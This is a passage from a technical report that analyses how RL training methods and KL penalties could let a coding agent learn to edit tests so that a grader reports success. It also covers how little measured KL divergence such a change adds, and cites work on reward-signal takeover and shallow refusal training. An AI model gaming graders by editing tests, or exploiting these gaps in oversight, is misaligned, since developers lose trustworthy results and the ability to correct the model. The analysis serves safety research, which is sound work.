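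**AIPO.** In the method of Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AIPO*, the model can consult three helpers while it works on a problem. One checks a conclusion, one supplies background knowledge and one solves a subproblem. Their replies become part of the response, and AIPO trains on those tokens with the weight

max(π, 0.2)

This is the plain ratio with a floor, so every outside token has a weight of at least 0.2.

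**Hint-guided training.** Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, use hints that GPT-4o wrote from reference solutions. When every attempt at a problem fails, their method, Guide, samples more attempts with the hint in the prompt. The importance ratio is

π(token | problem) / π_old(token | problem and hint)

Guide's per-token ratio is exact because its denominator is the token's probability under the true behavior policy. Guide then multiplies each ratio w by 1/(P90 + w), where P90 is the 90th percentile of the ratios in that response. If the hint changes few tokens, P90 should be near 1, so this rescaling would leave a rare token's ratio almost unchanged and halve the ratios near 1.

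The table uses u = 1/150,000 and γ = 1 for RL-PLUS, and a token probability of 0.5 under the hinted model for Guide. It leaves out Guide's rescaling and the overall factor of 0.1 that CHORD applies to its fine-tuning loss. The last column gives the number of demonstrations needed to raise the test edit's probability from one in a million to one half in the one-logit model.

| Method | Weight | At 0.000001 | At 0.01 | At 0.5 | Demonstrations needed |
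|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio, denominator 1 | π | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 |
| CHORD | π(1 − π) | 0.000001 | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 1,000,000 |
| Guide | π / π_hinted | 0.000002 | 0.02 | 1 | 500,000 |
| LUFFY | 0.1π / (π + 0.1)² | 0.00001 | 0.083 | 0.14 | 100,000 |
| AIPO | max(π, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 70 |
| RL-PLUS | 2π(1 − π)^γ / (π̂ + π_old) | 0.41 | 1.32 | 0.67 | 14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 |

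LUFFY makes the wait ten times shorter, but the wait would still be longer than most training runs. AIPO and RL-PLUS remove nearly all of it. If the edit started with a probability of one in a billion, it would need about 100 million demonstrations under LUFFY, 1,700 under RL-PLUS and 100 under AIPO.

### Whether the extra weight helps

AIPO's ablation is the most direct test of whether the plain ratio blocks useful learning. With the floor, a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model averaged 35.4 across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles. With the plain ratio it averaged 32.7, no better than the 32.8 it averaged when Liu and colleagues left the helpers' tokens out of the update.

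The helpers in that experiment were copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the improvement didn't require a stronger teacher. In the same set of experiments, LUFFY averaged 35.4 with traces from a much stronger 30-billion-parameter model, but only 32.9 with traces from the same 7-billion-parameter model, slightly below GRPO's 33.4.

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from replacing the source's probability with 1. The bound doesn't cover the floor, which changes the test edit's weight far more than this replacement does, raising it 200,000-fold.

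The evidence for RL-PLUS is harder to interpret. The full method averaged 53.4 on the six mathematics benchmarks that Yan and colleagues used, with the same base model. Dong and colleagues report these averages for other versions:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 53.4 |
| Without the factor (1 − π)^γ | 50.9 |
| Estimated source probability as the only denominator | 47.5 |
| GRPO without outside data | 45.5 |
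| Denominator of 1 | 44.6 |
| Snapshot policy as the denominator | 41.7 |

The factor that favors improbable tokens adds 2.5 points. Without it, RL-PLUS gives nearly all tokens a weight of about 4/3 at the start of a round, while the snapshot version gives them a weight of 1. Such similar weights shouldn't produce a gap of more than nine points. Either the uniform term is much larger in practice than the value used in the table, or something else differs between the runs, such as clipping.

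Zhang and colleagues found that favoring rare tokens can make a model perform worse than training it without expert data. They replaced CHORD's weight with (1 − π)^γ, the factor RL-PLUS uses. Accuracy on AMC, a mathematics competition, fell from 59.7 to 34.4, below the 55.0 reached by reinforcement learning without expert data. On tool use, the score was 73.4, compared with 77.1 without expert data.

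The difference may arise because the outside trace's advantage in RL-PLUS shrinks as the model learns to solve the problem, whereas CHORD's fine-tuning loss pushes the model toward every expert token throughout training. The CHORD experiments also started from an instruction-tuned model, which had more established behavior to lose than the base models in RL-PLUS.

Guide gained less, but it kept the protection of the importance ratio. It averaged 51.0 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for GRPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model and longer responses, Guide scored 56.3 and GRPO scored 52.9. Using hints on every problem, instead of only on those the model had failed, lowered the average to 41.0, about the same as fine-tuning on the reference solutions.

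Nath and colleagues found that training was unstable when they left the hint out of the denominator. For the test edit, leaving it out would raise the weight to 1, as any snapshot denominator would. Rarity also matters in their theorem about Guide's advantage over GRPO, where the predicted gain on a problem is proportional to the model's chance of solving it without the hint.

PPO's clipping also made Guide diverge after about 50 steps, so the method leaves it out. The Guide paper suggests that clipping inflated the small ratios of hinted tokens and caused unstable updates. This doesn't match PPO's rule, which drops tokens with small ratios only when their advantage is negative. Training more likely diverged because clipping removed the pressure against failed hinted responses but kept the pressure toward successful ones.

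### Rarity spread over several tokens

These weights apply to single tokens, but the running example treats the test edit as one action. A real edit might be improbable because it contains several moderately unusual tokens. If it begins with three tokens that each have a probability of 0.01, those three together have a probability of one in a million, but no token has a weight close to that small.

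For this edit to happen half the time, each of the three tokens has to reach a probability of about 0.79. In the one-logit model, that takes about 115 demonstrations with the plain ratio and a denominator of 1, and about 70 with LUFFY. A single token with a probability of one in a million would need a million demonstrations with the plain ratio and 100,000 with LUFFY.

The protection a per-token weight provides therefore depends on how the improbability is distributed across tokens. It is strong if the improbability is concentrated in one decisive token, such as the name of the test file in a command, but weak if the agent reaches the edit through a series of mildly unusual steps, each of which LUFFY's shaping function gives more weight. A developer who knows only how rarely a model edits tests can't tell which case applies.

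### The reward as a filter

LUFFY, RL-PLUS and AIPO each give the same weight to a clever algebraic substitution and an edit to a coding task's tests if they are equally improbable under the model. Only the advantage, which comes from the grader, can distinguish them. Checking the final answer is a reasonable filter in mathematics, but in coding, the grader may report success because the model edited the tests.

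LUFFY's data filter would keep such a trace because its outcome looks correct. The trace would have its largest advantage, 0.875, on tasks that the agent can't solve honestly. CHORD doesn't apply even this filter, since its fine-tuning loss trains the model to imitate every expert token.

If the grader catches the edit, the extra weight can help the developer. LUFFY would discard the trace before training. Under AIPO, if a helper suggested the edit and the response failed, the edit's tokens would have a negative advantage and a weight of at least 0.2, so the update would make them even less likely. Methods that restore the weight of rare tokens therefore need a more reliable grader than methods that leave it small.

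One of Zhang and colleagues' variants of CHORD trains only on the 5% of expert tokens where the model's entropy is highest, which suggests another possible filter. If the agent is nearly certain that it should repair the program honestly, entropy is close to zero, and the variant would probably skip the edit. It would give full weight to a useful step where the agent is undecided.

This variant scored 58.8 on AMC, compared with 59.7 for CHORD's usual weight. On AIME 2024, another mathematics competition, it scored 17.2, compared with 14.0. A developer could evidently leave out the tokens that contradict a confident model without losing much accuracy. The filter would fail if the agent were unsure which honest repair to make, because entropy would be high and the edit could also get full weight.

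### Effects on earlier behavior

Zhang and colleagues paid the most attention to how outside data changes a model's existing habits. Their original model used an average of 659 tokens on a mathematics problem, while the expert, DeepSeek-R1, used 6,132. After training with a version of CHORD without per-token weights, the model averaged 6,081 tokens and had almost completely adopted the expert's style. Adding the weights, which are small for improbable tokens, lowered the average to 2,444 and preserved much of the model's original brevity. Reinforcement learning alone produced an average of 1,423.

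On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge used to monitor general reasoning, CHORD scored 56.2 with per-token weights and 43.3 without them. Reinforcement learning alone scored 45.8.

Dong and colleagues tested models on programming after training them on mathematics. The base model scored 22.8 on LeetCode problems, the fine-tuned model scored 8.3, and the model trained with RL-PLUS scored 27.8. Yan and colleagues tested science and general reasoning and measured similarity to the source's text, and Liu and colleagues tested coding and puzzles. Nath and colleagues' framework for measuring progress includes a term for problems that a model could solve before training and can't solve afterward, but their plots show only the gains.

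All of these measures concern ability or style. RL-PLUS's programming score shows that a model can learn from improbable tokens in one field without losing skill in another. But a model can start editing tests and keep all of its programming skill, so the score doesn't show whether the model still avoids an action it used to avoid.

LUFFY, CHORD and RL-PLUS also train without a KL penalty, so their objectives don't penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. AIPO keeps a KL penalty with β = 0.001. Guide's objective also includes one, but its published algorithm replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each outer iteration.

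## How a KL penalty prices a move away from the reference model

A KL penalty adds an update that pulls the policy back toward the reference model. The test edit's probability can therefore stop rising even while outside traces keep pushing it up. Where it stops depends on the reward, the weight β and the edit's probability under the reference model.

### The price of an improbable action

In a single situation, the objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Moving a little probability from action b to action a changes the objective in proportion to

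R(a) − R(b) − β · [ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − ln(π(b)/π_ref(b))]

At the optimum no such move helps, so this expression is zero for every pair of actions. Solving for the policy gives

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimal policy is the reference model with each action's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

Suppose an action has a small reference probability p and earns Δ more reward than any alternative, where Δ is its reward lead. Its odds at the optimum are about p · exp(Δ/β), so it becomes as likely as not when

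Δ ≈ β · ln(1/p)

The right-hand side is the reward needed to offset the KL penalty on the action. For the test edit, ln(1/p) is 13.8 nats. The table shows the reward needed at several values of β, and the edit's final probability if its reward lead is 1.

| β | Price of the edit | Final probability with a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 0.0000027 |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.000028 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.022 |
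| 0.072 | 1.0 | about 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.99999 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | almost exactly 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | almost exactly 1 |

The outcome is very sensitive to β in the middle of this range. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.04 raises the probability of the edit from about 2% to nearly 100%.

Rarity adds much less to the penalty, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the reference probability. An edit with a reference probability of one in a billion would reach one half at β ≈ 0.048, compared with 0.072 for an edit at one in a million. At β = 0.001, an edit with a lead of 1 would remain less likely than not only if its reference probability were below about one in 10⁴³⁴.

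*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) derives the same trade-off between reward and reference probability for any two responses and tests it in a simulation. One response had a reward of 0.75, and a response less likely under the reference model had a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the trained policy would switch its preference at β ≈ 0.132, and the switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

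### Coefficients in current use

Most published coefficients are too low to restrain the edit. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1, at the high end, with a frozen reference model. *Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model* (2026) uses 0.04, and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses 0.01.

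Several recipes use a KL coefficient of 0.001, including *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trains a safety classifier. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) uses the same value in runs that begin entirely on offline samples and gradually switch to the model's own. *Through the Valley* (2025) uses 0.0001, which makes the penalty for the edit about 0.0014.

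Other recipes drop the penalty, for different reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because a reference model didn't fit in the memory of the two GPUs used for training. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disables it so that only the reward shapes the policy. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a KL term in its objective but lists its coefficient as 0, so a paper's formula alone doesn't show whether a run had a penalty. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) also disables the penalty, and cites a measured divergence below 0.3 over 150 steps as a sign of gradual change, although a small total divergence can include a large change in one rare behavior.

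A high β can lower performance, so developers have a practical reason to keep it low. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) found that larger values gave lower scores in mathematics training, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which took its reward from a model of human preferences, also found that a low β worked best, at around 0.01 to 0.02, with poor results at 0 and at 2.

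These coefficients aren't directly comparable, because the KL penalty is in units of reward and recipes scale rewards differently. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can't exceed 0.5 when rewards are 0 and 1, so a lead of 1 becomes a lead of at least 2 in any group that contains both outcomes. At β = 0.1, a lead of 2 would be enough to raise the edit's probability from about 2% to near certainty.

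### When both routes earn the same reward

If two actions earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)

This holds for any β above zero. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the optimum as a filter that raises the total probability of the responses the grader accepts without changing their relative probabilities.

The filter keeps test edits rare on tasks that the coding agent can already do. Suppose an honest repair and a test edit both earn a reward of 1. If the reference model repairs the program honestly 30% of the time, the edit makes up about 3 in a million of the accepted responses, even at β = 0.001. The edit's share rises to 1% if the honest repair has a reference probability of one in 10,000, and to 99% if that probability is one in 100 million. With a small β, nearly all of the agent's responses earn the reward,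 so these shares become the rates at which it edits tests.

The protection also requires the rewards to be exactly equal. *DeepSeek-V3.2* applies a length penalty to reasoning and agent tasks, and an edit to the tests may well be shorter than a real repair, which would give it a higher reward. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.014 would make the edit as likely as a repair the agent had nearly always made.

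GX-Chen and colleagues regard the preserved odds as a defect, since training never favors a correct but unusual answer over an equally correct common one. Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, picks a likely high-reward response z as an anchor and gives every other high-reward response y the reward

R(z) + β · [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

The added term cancels the penalty for actions that are improbable under the reference model. For the test edit at β = 0.1, it would cancel a penalty of about 1.4, and at the new optimum the agent would edit the tests as often as it repaired the program. The method needs only a small code change, and the developer might adopt it just to get more varied answers.

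Training can also depart from the optimum. Li and colleagues studied this in a network small enough for them to compute the probability of every possible answer. They trained it on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that also accepted one wrong answer per problem, and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted ones. Without a KL penalty, this share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one, the share averaged 16.0%, although the runs varied widely, and at three times the learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points.

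The cause was the shared parameters. Training on a problem where a wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on the other problems, while training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing an answer no longer mattered. A test edit resembles the shared answer because it can pass on almost any coding task. The network had about 100,000 parameters, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a language model.

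A KL penalty preserves whatever the reference model does, including its mistakes. A penalty of β = 0.3 brought the mix of accepted answers back to where it started. When each problem had its own wrong answer, this lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Rewarding the edit and imitating it

The listed trade-offs are between the KL penalty and reward. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations balances against the penalty at a different point, because its loss, −ln π, grows without limit as the demonstrated action becomes less probable.

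Suppose every demonstration in some situation shows the test edit. Let p be the edit's probability under the reference model, q its probability under the policy, and λ the weight on the KL penalty. If we treat everything else the agent might do as one alternative, the loss is

−ln q + λ · [q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q · L = 1/λ, where L = ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))

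L is the rise in the edit's log-odds since the start of training. With λ = 1, the solution is q ≈ 0.087 and L ≈ 11.5. With λ = 10, it is q ≈ 0.011 and L ≈ 9.3. The corresponding condition for a reward lead of 1 is L = 1/β, without the factor q.

| Weight on the KL penalty | Final probability with a reward lead of 1 | Final probability under imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.0000027 | 0.087 |
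| 10 | 0.0000011 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0000010 | 0.0014 |

With a KL weight of 1, the edit ends up about 32,000 times as likely under imitation as under reward. Keeping its probability down to two in a million would take a weight of β ≈ 1.4 with reward, but λ ≈ 720,000 with imitation. Adding demonstrations that lack the edit lowers its probability more than a moderate increase in λ does. If only 1% of the demonstrations showed the edit, its probability would settle near 0.12% at λ = 1.

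Imitation ends higher because its gradient on the edit doesn't shrink as q gets smaller, while the reward's gradient and the penalty's opposing gradient both do.

Reinforcement learning on outside traces follows the same trade-off between advantage and movement from the reference model if the importance ratio's denominator is the source's true probability, but it behaves more like imitation if the denominator is the snapshot policy's probability. Suppose a run uses the snapshot policy's probability, one response in eight is an outside trace that contains the edit, and the edit's advantage stays at +1. At β = 0.1, the edit's probability then settles near 30%, instead of the 2% it would reach under the normal trade-off.

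### Why the penalty doesn't resist the first step

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the KL divergence between them is zero. This is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero, and the penalty does not change the first update.

The pull grows as the policy moves away. With a reward lead of Δ, the average update to the edit's logit is proportional to

q(1 − q) · (Δ − β·L)

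Each one-nat rise in the log-odds therefore reduces the reward's push by β. When an edit has become ten times as likely, its log-odds have risen by 2.3 nats, so with Δ = 1 and β = 0.04 the penalty cancels only 9% of the push. Even when the edit's probability reaches one half, the penalty cancels only 55%.

Under imitation, the penalty resists early updates even less. At λ = 1, when the edit has become ten times as likely, the penalty cancels about 0.002% of the push. In the one-logit model with a learning rate of 1, the edit's probability gets close to 1% within about nine steps, much as it would without a penalty. A developer comparing the first few updates of runs with and without a KL penalty would see almost no difference in the edit's probability.

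*Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies training with an unreliable grader, proves in a simplified model that any β above zero creates a single stable balance point short of complete collapse into bad responses. The paper adds that this point can be arbitrarily close to collapse as β shrinks. A fixed reference model therefore creates a barrier in the sense used in this report, but at β = 0.001, the barrier against a test edit with a reward lead of 1 sits at a probability so close to 1 that it has no practical effect.

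A KL penalty can also pull back too late to protect good behavior. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Under the plain policy gradient, the probability of that response becomes exponentially small before it recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy approach the best reward has no noticeable effect until after the probability has fallen. The problem is a worst case built for a proof, but it uses exact gradients and no shared parameters, so neither sampling noise nor interference between situations can explain the fall.

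### Estimating the divergence from samples

The calculations so far use the exact KL divergence, which requires summing over every possible response. That is impractical in training, so the software estimates the divergence from the tokens in the batch. The simplest estimator, K1, is ln(π/π_ref) for each sampled token. K3 adds π_ref/π − 1 to K1. This term averages to zero over the policy's own samples and usually makes the estimate less noisy.

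K1 and K3 both give the right value on average, but differentiating them doesn't necessarily give the right gradient. The divergence depends on the policy in two ways, through the probabilities inside the logarithm and through which tokens the policy samples. Software that differentiates the estimate as part of the loss captures only the first. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating K1 this way gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model. Differentiating K3 gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's actions.

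GRPO commonly uses K3 in the loss. The formula for GRPO's update in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, makes the consequence easy to see. For each sampled token, the penalty changes the advantage by

β · (π_ref/π − 1)

The K3 penalty can never lower the advantage by more than β. Earlier systems put a K1 penalty in the reward instead, which changes the advantage by −β · ln(π/π_ref). For an edit whose probability has risen from one in a million to one half, K1 subtracts about 13.1β from the advantage, compared with about β for K3.

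The reversed divergence has a different optimum, which Tang and Munos and GX-Chen and colleagues both give as

π*(a) = β · π_ref(a) / (Λ − R(a))

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the test edit with a lead of 1, the reward pushes the logit by q(1 − q) and the penalty pulls it back by β(q − p). Once q is much larger than p, these balance at q ≈ 1 − β. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general version, in which the probability left outside the best strategy is at most β(1 − p)/Δ. The edit's rarity has almost disappeared from the price.

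| Estimator and where it enters | Average effect | Edit's final probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct KL penalty | 0.022 |
| K3 in the loss | Reversed KL penalty | 0.90 |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty | near 1 |

The reversal doesn't change the odds between equally rewarded actions, because the denominator depends only on the reward. K3 in the loss therefore still keeps the edit rare when an honest repair earns the same reward. When the edit earns more, β would have to be about as large as the extra reward to keep it rare. Even at β = 1, the edit's probability would settle near one in a thousand, compared with less than three in a million under the correct penalty.

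A third estimator, K2, is half the squared logarithm of the ratio. It has the wrong value on average, but *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that differentiating it gives the correct gradient for a single token.

Shah and colleagues compared K1 and K3, each placed in the reward or in the loss, by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics. K1 in the loss was often unstable, and K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable. At β = 0.05, a Qwen model trained with K1 in the reward scored higher than one trained with K3 in the loss, with average relative improvements of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science subjects outside the training data. The version that scored higher is also the one that penalizes actions for being rare under the reference model, but these tests measured accuracy, so they don't show how either version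 treats an action that starts with a probability of one in a million.

Even a correct KL estimator has almost no effect on the edit's probability in batches that don't contain the edit, and at first nearly all batches of the agent's own samples lack it. Meanwhile, outside traces can raise that probability in every batch.

Applying the penalty to the outside tokens adds another bias, because the policy didn't sample them. Suppose a run uses K3 in the loss without an importance ratio, uses 1 as the denominator of the reward term's ratio, and has β = 0.001. Each outside edit then gets a reward push of about 0.000001, while the pull can grow to 0.001. The edit would stall after its probability rose by about 0.1%. This barrier is accidental, and it would fail if something else raised the edit's probability above about one in a thousand, because the push would then exceed the pull. If the denominator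 were the snapshot policy's probability instead, the push would be 1 and the pull at most 0.001, so there would be no barrier.

DeepSeek-AI corrects K3 by multiplying it by the importance ratio between the current policy and the older one that generated the text, which makes the gradient unbiased. This also fixes a problem in the opposite case, where a token has become much less likely than under the reference model. Uncorrected K3 pushes such a token back up with an unbounded weight of about π_ref/π. If the reference model edited tests 1% of the time and later training had lowered this to one in a million, a single sampled edit would get an upward push of nearly 10,000β, which would work against the restraint the agent had learned since.

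### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference model can eventually hold back useful learning too. The survey describes runs with a fixed reference that stall after a few hundred steps as the accumulated penalty comes to dominate the objective. The ProRL method avoids this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy.

The formula for the optimum shows what a reset does. If each period of training reaches its optimum before the reference changes, then after k periods

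π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a) · exp(k·R(a)/β)

where π_0 is the original reference model. Training for k periods at weight β has the same end point as training once at weight β/k. With β = 0.1 and a reward lead of 1, the test edit ends the first period near 2% and the second at 99.8%. With β = 1, a setting that would hold it below three in a million against a fixed reference, it passes one half in the 14th period.

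DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run had 26 periods of 400 steps, with the reference model reset between periods. Over the whole run, these resets would let the edit overcome any β below about 1.9. The actual β was too low to restrain the edit even in the first period. This calculation gives the fastest change that resets permit. An edit that depends on exactly corrected data would barely move in 400 steps, so the size of its reward push would limit it more than the penalty.

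Resets weaken the barrier, and Huang and colleagues recommend them for that reason. A strong penalty keeps the problem easy between resets, and the policy can still reach the best reward through a series of small moves. They prove that several algorithms with resets learn efficiently when the starting model already gives good responses reasonably often. Their analysis also covers the squared-loss methods used to train the Kimi models, where the reference moves implicitly, so a run can have a moving reference even if its configuration has no setting for one.

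Some methods update the reference more often. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains its GRPO baseline from scratch with a KL penalty (β = 0.04) toward the policy that generated the current batch. The penalty stabilizes training, which collapsed without it when rewards were sparse. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average of the policy as its reference. Both references follow the policy, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but doesn't determine where it ends up.

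Resetting the reference model doesn't change the odds between equally rewarded actions, because each period multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. An agent that can earn full reward honestly would keep its original ratio of test edits to honest repairs at each period's optimum, however many times the reference changed. If the edit earns more reward than the honest repair, by any margin Δ, each reset lets that ratio rise by another factor of exp(Δ/β).

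## Why a small total KL can still permit a large change in behavior

One different choice can change what a whole response does, but it adds to the KL divergence only once. The divergence over a response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, averaged over the responses the policy writes. Suppose the agent always makes the test edit and otherwise writes exactly as the reference model would. The edit adds the full 13.8 nats and the other tokens add nothing, which averages 0.028 nats per token over a 500-token response.

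An agent that makes the edit only some of the time pays much less.

| How often the agent edits the tests | KL over the response | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.00016 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.0021 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 0.012 |
| Always | 13.8 | 0.028 |

In the first row, test edits have become 10,000 times as common, yet the KL is less than a tenth of a nat. Averaging over a batch makes the change even harder to see, because the batch includes prompts that offer no chance to edit tests. If one prompt in 100 offers the chance, always taking it adds only 0.00028 nats to the average KL per token.

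A limit on the average KL per token also allows more total KL as responses get longer. An average of 0.05 nats allows 25 nats in a 500-token response and 250 nats in a 5,000-token response, enough for 18 choices that each had a probability of one in a million.

### How few tokens carry a change

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. Training with DAPO barely changed next-token probabilities at more than 83% of positions, and training with GRPO barely changed them at more than 98%. Replacing a small share of the base model's tokens with a trained model's choices as the base model wrote raised its accuracy toward the trained model's level. Substituting a similarly small share of the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses erased the gains.

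The DAPO run had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why so few positions changed. The experiment shows that a few token choices can decide the outcome. It doesn't show that training readily makes a one-in-a-million token likely, because most of the shifts were between tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

A model's refusal of harmful requests can also depend on a few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with their base versions on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two versions was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Making the Llama base model begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%.

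Those models are now old, and the pattern isn't universal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding how to respond. The model's divergence from the version without safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades.

A penalty could be larger for a decisive choice if it compared the states that two policies reach instead of their choices. If the agent edits the tests at the start of a 500-token response, every later state contains the altered tests. The KL divergence between the policies' states would then average about 13.8 nats per step, compared with 0.028 for their choices. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that penalizing differences in visited states can prevent reward hacking while increasing the true reward.

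### Why a predictor can't rule out simple actions

All these KL values depend on the probability that the reference model gives the edit. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this probability can be too high even if the reference model learned from people who would never make the edit.

They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has too little evidence to rule out every action that the people it imitates would avoid, so it gives some of those actions a meaningful probability. An optimizer can then find such an action and make it common.

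Cohen and colleagues also argue that behavior earning nearly the maximum reward tends to have a short description, such as "take control of the reward signal and keep it at its maximum". They add that a predictor that gives simpler hypotheses more weight (Occam's razor) is especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior in a new situation. The actions that a developer most wants to exclude may therefore be among those that add the least KL.

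An agent can be close to a predictor but far from the people the predictor was trained to imitate. Suppose trusted programmers never edit tests, and a predictor trained on their work gives the edit a probability of one in a million. The programmers' divergence from the predictor is only about 0.000001 nats, so the predictor would look nearly perfect in ordinary training. An agent that copies the predictor has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the programmers, because it sometimes edits tests.

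### A price set by description length

Cohen and colleagues make the argument exact by using Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction over every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's initial weight.

Their main theorem concerns the moment when something happens for the first time. From then on, for any target below the maximum achievable reward, some policy exceeds the target while its total KL from the predictor stays under a fixed bound. The bound grows with the length of the shortest programs for three things:

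- the reward function
- a test for whether the new event has happened
- the target reward multiplied by the probability the predictor gave to the history so far

The bound also includes a constant, but it doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps acting.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about the people with a second one that makes the same predictions until the new event and predicts reward-maximizing actions afterward. If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits of program, it starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Both fit the earlier data equally well, so about a millionth of the predictor's total weight still supports reward maximization when the event occurs. The agent can therefore switch to maximizing reward and continue indefinitely while adding at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, to the total KL.

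Real programs are much longer than 20 bits. The constant alone has to cover a search procedure, Bayes' rule and some conditional statements. Even 100 bytes of code would raise the bound to about 555 nats, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a response with a KL budget of 20 nats. It is more relevant to a long-lived agent with a per-token KL budget, since 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats over a million tokens.

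More training data helps very little. It raises the bound, because events that have never happened become harder to describe as data accumulates. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. That event could be as ordinary as a step counter reaching a round number. Until it happens, the agent can imitate the predictor, which keeps its whole KL budget available for afterward.

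They still prefer KL to a limit on total variation, the amount of probability moved. They prove that under a total variation limit, the optimal policy raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even when the reference is the trusted people themselves. KL at least rules out any action whose reference probability is exactly zero.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. The Mixtral base model played the student and also served as the reference model. A small classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent tried to maximize the total score over a 256-token transcript. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5.

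A constant KL penalty per token didn't work well, because when it was low enough for the agent to learn, the reward outweighed it once the agent found a good strategy. Instead, the agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole episode, and its network was designed to keep within it.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing, and the student also stayed silent. The agent used much of the budget in the first few exchanges, after which the reference model also assigned a higher probability to further silence. The agent also used some of the budget on a one-time switch from double to single spacing, which fit more empty replies into the transcript. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget moving toward silence and only partly succeeded.

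GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the agent with the larger budget, counting the reference model as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

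The researchers also doubled the episode length while keeping the total KL budget fixed, which halved the average KL per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Someone looking only at the per-token average would have expected a smaller change in behavior.

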